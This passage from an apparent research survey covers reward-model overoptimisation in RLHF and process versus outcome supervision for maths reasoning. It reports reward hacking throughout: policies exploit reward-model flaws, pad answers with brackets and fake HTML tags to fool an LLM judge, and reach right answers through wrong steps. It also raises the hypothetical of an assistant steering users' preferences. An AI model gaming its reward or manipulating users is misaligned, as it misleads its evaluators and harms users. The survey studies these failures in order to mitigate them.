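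Larger proxies had a smaller b in both formulas and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while using 8,000 different ones gave a clear improvement. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

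Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked more closely at the effect of the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The proxies then chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold gain rose roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted about equally well, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

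Their theory also suggests how far to optimise. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL. They tested the law with best-of-N sampling and with an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, so it still needs testing with a trained policy and human labels.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

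### Equal accuracy, different teaching

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two reward models with the same accuracy can train very different policies. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed. On Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, the 25 mid-sized reward models averaged 68.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

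Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can still disagree about which answer is best. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Each model also scored the answers it picked well above the scores that models from other pretraining runs gave them, and using larger models didn't close this gap. Reinforcement learning on summaries made the disagreement worse. In effect, the random seed determines which errors the policy can exploit, and held-out accuracy doesn't reveal them.

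A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still make training slow. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The rankings are the same, but the first set of scores provides a much weaker training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that learning is slow when *reward variance* is low, meaning that the answers the model being trained is likely to give receive similar scores. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer.

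To test this, they treated a strong reward model's scores as the true reward, then moved those scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. Training on it raised true reward much more slowly than training on a learned model that had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of pairs from the starting policy correctly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on some learned models raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

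Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models. Training against the one with the most variance raised that model's own score the most, but because the model was inaccurate, true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, so a single leaderboard isn't enough to choose one. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in the main experiments doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so low variance may slow GRPO less.

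### Keeping the policy close

The most common remedy is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, where the reward model is most reliable. Gao and colleagues found that runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty did no more than stopping early would have done. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

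The penalty did better in later experiments with other settings. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions and stopped each run early according to its win rate. The final model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one, so the penalty improved results here beyond what early stopping achieved alone.

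However, a strong penalty can limit the policy's performance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a penalty weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent overoptimisation of a single reward model, but left the policy substantially worse than it could have been. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

### Asking several reward models

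An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models, which ideally make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose four reward models score an answer at 0.5 and the fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 3.0. The average is 1.0, so this answer would beat one that all five score at 0.8. The lowest score is 0.5, and subtracting half the variance from the average also gives 0.5, so both cautious methods choose the other answer. If all five models share the flaw and score the answer at 3.0, none of the methods helps.

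Coste and colleagues treated a gold model's scores as the truth and flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the plain average led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious methods did not. With the noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. This was a twentieth of the penalty the single reward model needed, and it did not noticeably reduce performance.

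Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after working with human comparisons. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did best. The summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. But even the best ensembles rewarded some features more than people did. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. In the human data, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so annotators had shown no preference for them. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones.

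Every member of the ensemble favoured these habits. Reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, but they can all make the same mistakes far from it, and reinforcement learning can push the policy there. Using reward models from different families doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, such an ensemble lowered judge-rated quality compared with training without extra checks, and so did a length penalty.

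Ensembles also take more memory and computation, especially when each member is pretrained separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explores a way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty with less computation, but an estimate based on one model could share that model's blind spots.

### Fresh labels for the current policy

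If the reward model fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain it, as Bai and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that a and b stay the same. The total gain is then

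$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k$$

Relabelling adds b·d·ln k to the gain, where k is the number of rounds. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, a third round adds 0.41·b·d, and a fourth adds 0.29·b·d. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the gain would grow without limit.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated relabelling with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it gave the policy less room to improve.

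At the Skywork project's prices and pace, a round of 10,000 new comparisons by human annotators would cost $1,000 to $7,000 and take three to five weeks. The new comparisons would correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but not biases the annotators share.

A developer with a small supply of reliable scores could instead use them during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested random audits, which use a gold reward to check some of the answers and penalize the policy. Checking one answer in ten with a penalty of 1 gives the same expected penalty as checking one in a hundred with a penalty of 10. At the same expected penalty, frequent mild audits raised judge-rated quality, while rare severe ones barely changed it. This may be because rare audits leave most training updates uncorrected. With eight answers per group, 92% of groups would contain no audited answer at a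 rate of one in a hundred, compared with 43% at one in ten.

### Avoiding narrow peaks

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that many reward hacks are *sharp*, meaning that a small change to the policy would lose much of the reward. A wrong answer might fool a grader only with a particular arrangement of brackets, while a good answer should still be good after slight rewording. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, penalises the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters. This steers training towards policies whose reward is less sensitive to small changes.

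To estimate the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the added time was small by comparison.

The same idea may explain why it helps to periodically replace the KL penalty's reference copy with the current policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. When Ackermann and colleagues did this on a summarisation task, the gradient shrank late in each period between resets, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no real difference for one of the other three models.

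Explicit gradient regularisation without a KL penalty did even better on general instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty, but the gains for two smaller models were under two points. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so these figures measure how well the policy matched that model's preferences, and people might judge the responses differently.

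One experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reward was a grade from 1 to 5 from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer. For comparison, the team also trained with a rule that checked the answer and its format. The table gives the percentage of test problems each policy solved after training.

| Reward | Regularisation | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
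|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | none | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| rule | none | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| rule | KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| rule | gradient | 56.2 | 75.7 |
| LLM judge | none | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| LLM judge | KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| LLM judge | gradient | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, training against the judge sharply raised the judge's scores while the larger policy's accuracy collapsed to far below where it started. The team saw policies adding excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags to their answers. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty for both policies, but the judge still didn't work as well as the rule, even though it only had to compare each solution with a known answer. The figures for the larger policy come from single runs.

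The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text well. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that if a reward model is wrong across a flat region, regularisation might steer the policy towards it. They didn't see this happen, but conversation seems a likely place for it. Answering in lists or agreeing with the user can raise the score across many prompts and wordings, so these habits may produce a flat region rather than a sharp peak.

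## What did Lightman et al. show about rewarding each step?

The reward models described so far give one score to a whole answer, so training reinforces its bad steps along with its good ones. Judging each step separately might avoid this. Researchers call feedback on the final result *outcome supervision* and feedback on each intermediate step *process supervision*. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores the whole answer, and a *process reward model* (PRM) scores every step. Most comparisons of the two approaches use maths, because people can check the steps and a program can check the final answer.

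### Right answers from wrong steps

In one word problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. One model correctly calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12. Outcome supervision gives this solution full reward because its final answer is right.

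The example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of grade-school problems from GSM8K. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate either complete human-written solutions, a form of process supervision, or its own solutions that reached the right answer. The model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. In the table, *trace error* is the percentage of solutions with a correct final answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

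| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two kinds of training led to similar final-answer error rates but quite different trace error rates. The trace error rates are noisy, however. The 19.8% trace error rate would be 7.9% counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, and 31.7% counting every mistake that either marked.

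With the training held fixed, the PRM was only slightly better than the ORM. The ORM seems to have learned to check steps without step labels, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer. Their PRM had also learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, so more labels might have given it a clearer advantage.

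### Labelling 800,000 steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. A version of GPT-4 not trained with RLHF wrote the solutions, one step per line.

Human labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous). A step that was technically valid but a poor idea, for example, could be marked neutral, which let the team decide later whether to count such steps as good or bad. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Those problems include 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 for testing.

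The labels used for training stop at the first mistake. One problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution begins by restating the task, which the labeller marked neutral because it was harmless but made no progress. The third step claims that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, but that product is 320,000. The labeller marked this step negative and didn't label the rest of the solution.

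Stopping at the first mistake made the comparison with outcome supervision simpler. If a solution is correct, both kinds of feedback show that every step is right. If it is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. Stopping there also keeps the human work similar for both kinds of supervision when a task has no easily checked answer, because a person judging a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

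On MATH, however, a program can check the final answer almost for free, while step labels are expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that PRM800K would have taken thousands of hours even at five seconds per label, although 800,000 labels at that speed would take about 1,100 hours. The labeller of the 20! problem spent four minutes and 38 seconds on seven ratings, including some for alternative versions of a step, or about 40 seconds each. At that pace, the dataset would have taken about 8,800 hours. At the crowdworker rate of about $16 an hour from the hate-speech study, 1,100 hours would cost about $18,000 and 8,800 hours about $140,000, and people who can check competition maths probably charge more. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that answers with more steps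 also cost more to label.

To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly avoided solutions with obvious errors and looked for *convincing wrong-answer* solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each such solution, so a label was likely to correct that mistake. The team retrained the PRM several times and used each new version to choose the next solutions to label.

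### From step probabilities to one score

The finished PRM reads a solution once and gives a probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, it needs a single number for each, and Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose a four-step solution has probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97. Its score is 0.36. Another solution with four steps at 0.90 scores 0.66, so the PRM chooses it, even though the first solution has higher probabilities at three of its four steps.

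An average can hide a serious mistake in a long solution. If nineteen steps each have a 0.99 probability of being correct and one has a probability of 0.10, the average is 0.95, slightly higher than for a solution with all twenty steps at 0.94. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.08 for the first solution and 0.29 for the second.

Taking the product also fits the way the labels were collected. The labels stop at the first mistake, so the PRM is trained to estimate the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. If these estimates are accurate, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

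However, the product penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.98 each score 0.67, about the same as four steps at 0.90 each. Some penalty is reasonable, since every step is another chance to go wrong. But if the PRM gives 0.98 to routine steps that are certainly correct, its small errors multiply, and a solution scores lower because it is written out in more detail. A policy trained on this score might learn to fit its reasoning into fewer steps.

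Other tasks may need a different rule. In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that require several software tools, taking the highest step score worked best by far, perhaps because a model can recover from a failed tool call.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

For each of the 500 test problems, the GPT-4 model generated up to 1,860 solutions. The PRM and an ORM each chose one, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's for 72.4%, and the most common answer for 69.6%. The PRM did best however many solutions there were to choose from, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased, which suggests that it overrated fewer wrong solutions than the ORM did.

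The scores are now of historical interest. The 500 problems became the MATH500 benchmark. Yin and colleagues' small model did slightly better on it after training with a verifier.

The two reward models were also trained on very different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and contained 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, while the PRM's consisted mostly of solutions with wrong answers. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have given it too few correct solutions, and adding PRM800K's solutions to its random samples didn't help. The ORM's labels also came from checking final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning was labeled correct.

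### Why the step labels helped

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with models that had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the large PRM did the labelling. The team trained three sets of small reward models on the same solutions and changed only the labels:

- the large PRM's judgement of each step
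- the large PRM's judgement of the whole solution
- a check of the final answer

The models trained on step judgements did best at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Those trained on whole-solution judgements did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks, because the large PRM could reject a right answer that came from wrong steps. Such lucky solutions therefore explain part of the PRM's original lead, but not why step judgements beat whole-solution judgements, since the large PRM supplied both. Step judgements have that advantage because they show where the mistake is.

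Any errors the small PRMs copied from the large PRM wouldn't have raised their results, because the test measured correct final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports a gain of about 8 percentage points from process supervision and estimates that matching it with outcome supervision would take roughly eight times as much pretraining. That estimate assumes a steady relationship between computation and performance, based on only two model sizes.

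Knowing where the mistake is may be less essential in principle. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a method that recovers step scores from outcomes. It looks for step scores that add up to the known total for each solution. If solutions with a certain step usually fail and similar ones without it succeed, the step gets a low score. They prove that the error in predicting a new policy's total reward is at most proportional to

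$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,H^3}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps and n the number of solutions with known outcomes. C is large if the new policy often takes steps that were rare in the data. With C fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions for the same guarantee.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms rather than a basic statistical barrier. This is compatible with the small-scale experiment, because an eightfold increase in data is still a large practical burden. They also assume that the outcome is the true total of the step rewards, so their proof doesn't cover right answers reached by luck.

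Lightman and colleagues also used the small models to test their strategy for choosing which solutions to label. A small PRM, the *selector*, scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They estimate that this made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. If the same ratio held for PRM800K, random selection would have needed about 2.1 million labels. But retraining the selector during the process made it unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the final reward models were no better. It is therefore unclear how much repeated retraining contributed to PRM800K, where they couldn't afford to test it separately. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) later used a different rule, labelling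 the solutions for which its PRM's predictions were least certain.

### Newer exams and other subjects

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on recent American exams: Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which secondary-school students take for university-level courses, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. The reward models chose from 100 solutions to each question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

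| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but the counts in its table add up to 234, which also fits the PRM's overall percentage. The PRM did best on every exam, although it beat the ORM on the AMC by only three or four questions. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams, so what it had learned from MATH transferred poorly to them.

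Step labels can also help outside maths and science. When a PRM and an ORM chose among attempts at *ToolComp*'s tasks by a model without task-specific training, the PRM picked a correct attempt 42.65% of the time and the ORM 23.89%. But those tasks also have answers to check against.

This method of collecting labels would be harder to use for conversation. Lightman and colleagues checked final answers against known ones to find convincing wrong solutions. There is no known answer to what the woman should write to her sister, so a developer would need another way to find bad replies that the reward model scores highly. People may also disagree about which sentence in a reply is the first mistake, or whether the reply contains one.

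### Reasoning that people endorse

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results, also argues that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", whereas outcome supervision may reward reasoning that people would reject. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. Process supervision improved performance, so OpenAI says the tax was negative, "at least in the math domain". It acknowledges that nobody knew how far the result would generalise.

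A year earlier, the research organisation Ought had made a broader case for process supervision in *The spectrum* (2022). Ought argued that training on outcomes will eventually lead to reward hacking as systems become more capable. It also argued that process supervision could help in cases where outcomes are unavailable or take years to arrive, such as personal decisions.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a chat assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction, which may learn to steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward if it later changes the user's preferences. The assistant could still manipulate the user this way, but training wouldn't favour it.

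These arguments depend on people being able to judge the steps. Ought describes the basic problem as breaking a long task into short parts that make sense on their own. A labeller can verify a line of algebra, but may approve a step in personal advice only because it sounds considerate. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues note that most of a language model's reasoning may happen inside its network, where nobody labels it.

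Ought also expected outcome-based training to have a lasting advantage, because developers can nearly always improve a measure by optimising for it directly. The success of DeepSeek's R1-Zero fits that expectation.

The evidence that rewarding each step improves reasoning is weaker than the evidence that it improves answers. Lightman and colleagues measured only whether the chosen solutions had correct final answers, not how many contained wrong steps. They also deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so no model learned to reason from their PRM. Uesato and colleagues had trained policies against both kinds of reward model by having them imitate the highest-scoring solutions or steps. Among policies first trained to imitate human-written solutions, trace error was 3.8% with the PRM and 3.4% with the ORM, a difference well within the noise.

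## Can step labels be made cheaply and used in training?

People spent thousands of hours labelling PRM800K. For maths, a developer can avoid most of that work by having a language model finish a partly written solution several times. A program then counts how often the model reaches the right answer.

### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a model called the *completer* reads the solution up to and including that step and writes N different endings. The *soft* label is the share of endings that reach the right answer:

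$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of correct endings}}{N}$$

The *hard* label is 1 if at least one ending is correct and 0 otherwise. If six of eight endings are correct, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues used eight endings per step to label about 440,000 solutions. If those solutions averaged six steps, the completer generated about 21 million endings. People taking 40 seconds per label would have needed about 29,000 hours to label the same steps.

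To check the labels, the team labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four endings per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, but more endings made them less accurate. If each ending has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four endings and 57% with eight, so hard labels count more wrong steps as correct when there are more endings.

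A false step can get a high label if a capable completer corrects the mistake or if the mistake doesn't affect the answer. In the face-mask problem, "there are 2 days in a day" leads directly to the right answer, so most endings would probably succeed despite the false statement. A weak completer causes the opposite error. If it has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem after a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight endings fail and the step gets a label of 0. Writing more endings can't separate this step from a wrong one with a 10% chance of recovery, because both have the same success rate.

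So these labels measure what reinforcement learning researchers call *value*, a forecast of how the rest of the solution will go. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* proves that a model trained to predict outcomes from partial solutions learns this value. Value is useful for deciding which partial solution to continue. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, choosing steps by value solved 78.7% of puzzles, while a majority vote over 100 ordinary attempts solved 11.7%. However, value is a poor substitute for judging whether a step is correct.

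### Sampled, model-judged and human labels

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests that judgement on 3,400 solutions to maths problems. A model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. A model that approves everything gets 100% on the flawless solutions and 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is 0.

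In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory compared three sources of step labels. They trained PRMs on sampled labels like Math-Shepherd's, on labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step, and on PRM800K's human labels. They tested each PRM on *ProcessBench*, which several of them had helped create, and had it choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven maths and science benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, and the ProcessBench score.

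| Source of step labels | Solutions | Correct answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sampled (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| sampled (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| model-judged (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, even though PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, was the smallest. The datasets also contained different problems and solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The two middle rows are easier to compare because they use the same solutions, and the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher than the sampled ones.

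The four PRMs' best-of-8 results hardly differ, and all are below the 66.2% achieved by a simple majority vote. In this test, a PRM gets credit for choosing a solution with the right answer even if the reasoning is wrong, and such solutions are common on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. When a solution had a correct answer but a wrong step, the PRM trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it 3.8% of the time.

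Wang and colleagues had earlier found that their labels worked better than PRM800K's on MATH, but they measured only final answers. Their dataset was also four times larger, and its solutions were more like those in the test.

Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the sampled labels and the judge's labels agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger filtered set scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels and 61.2 for the judge itself when asked to find errors directly. Cheap labels can therefore train a better PRM than the available human labels, at least on problems with known answers.

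### Training against step scores

Wang and colleagues' PRM also worked as a reward in reinforcement learning, which finding errors doesn't guarantee. When the PRM rewarded every step, Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. When an ORM rewarded only the complete solution, the model reached 31.3% on MATH and 81.8% on GSM8K.

After reinforcement learning improved the policy, the PRM no longer beat a majority vote at choosing among the policy's solutions. Before training, the PRM's choice among 256 solutions was right on 37.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 35.1% for the majority vote. After training, the PRM's choice was right on 41.1% and the majority vote on 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the stronger policy.

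DeepSeek, where some of the *Math-Shepherd* team worked, later tried PRMs early in R1's development and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarises the reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1*. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. A model-based process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model complicates the whole process.

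The construction of *ProcessBench* supports the first two reasons. Splitting solutions at line breaks, the usual way to separate steps, produced pieces of very uneven size, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions again. Their annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions, yet the team discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three annotators, out of up to five, agreed on the first error.

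There is also direct evidence of reward hacking. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained policies on a single score that combined a PRM's step scores. The PRM's scores rose during training, but the accuracy of the final answers stayed flat. Reward hacking may still not be inevitable, since Math-Shepherd's step rewards did improve accuracy. The risk probably grows with the length of training, and R1-Zero was trained for more than 10,000 training steps.

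### Keeping the checked answer in charge

Several methods developed since DeepSeek's decision still use step rewards but limit their effect when they conflict with a checked answer.

One way is to derive the step rewards from outcomes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model on whole solutions labelled right or wrong and uses its probabilities as an *implicit* PRM. The reward for a step is

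$$r_{\text{step}} = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{step})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{step})}$$

where π_φ is the probability that the trained model gives the step, π_ref is the probability from a reference model, and β is a scaling constant. The step rewards add up to the solution's score, and training raises this total for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. If the trained model finds a step twice as likely as the reference model does, the step earns 0.69β. If it finds the step half as likely, the step loses the same amount. In experiments with eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, adding step labels brought no further improvement.

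Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced PRIME in 2025, a method that combines implicit step rewards with the outcome reward in reinforcement learning. The two PRMs from that project are poor at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues measured ProcessBench scores of about 31 for both, and their best-of-8 choices were right about 62% of the time, four points below a majority vote. These results suggest that learning which solutions succeed isn't enough to learn which steps are correct. The PRMs may still help in training, because a reward can favour useful steps without identifying the first mistake.

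VeriGate instead uses a PRM only when the answer check gives no information. In GRPO, a prompt provides no training signal if every sampled answer fails. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail on all eight answers in a group 66% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct answers for 45.6% of the MATH training prompts. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the figure was still 39.9%.

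When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate uses the ordinary GRPO advantage. When all answers are wrong, it adds each step's PRM score to those of all later steps in that solution, then compares this sum with the average over all steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues report that accuracy across six benchmarks improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

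They prove that a policy gains nothing by shifting or scaling all these sums equally within a group. This protection doesn't extend to solution length. Suppose one wrong solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, and another has ten that score 0.6 each. The sums at the first step are 3.6 and 6.0, and the sums average 3.0 across all 14 steps. The longer solution's first step is therefore reinforced five times as strongly, although its steps are worse.

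The PRM also has the most influence on prompts where every answer fails, which are likely to be the hard ones where it is least reliable. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500 but much less well on a harder set, where it gave many correct solutions low scores. As a safeguard, the answer check takes over as soon as the policy finds a correct solution.

Step scores can also guide training without being part of the reward. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fix software bugs. The model starts four attempts at each task, and every 13 turns a scorer rates the unfinished ones. Training continues each promising attempt in two different ways and stops the worst, but the reward still depends on the outcome of the task. This improved results by up to 5.0 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified,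 a set of real programming problems. Scoring errors mainly waste sampling, although a good attempt stopped too early still counts as a failure.

### Are step labels necessary in principle?

These methods are all meant to extract more information from outcomes. Jia and colleagues, whose method recovers step rewards from known totals, argue that outcomes already contain nearly enough information. Their proof assumes that the true reward is among the method's candidates.

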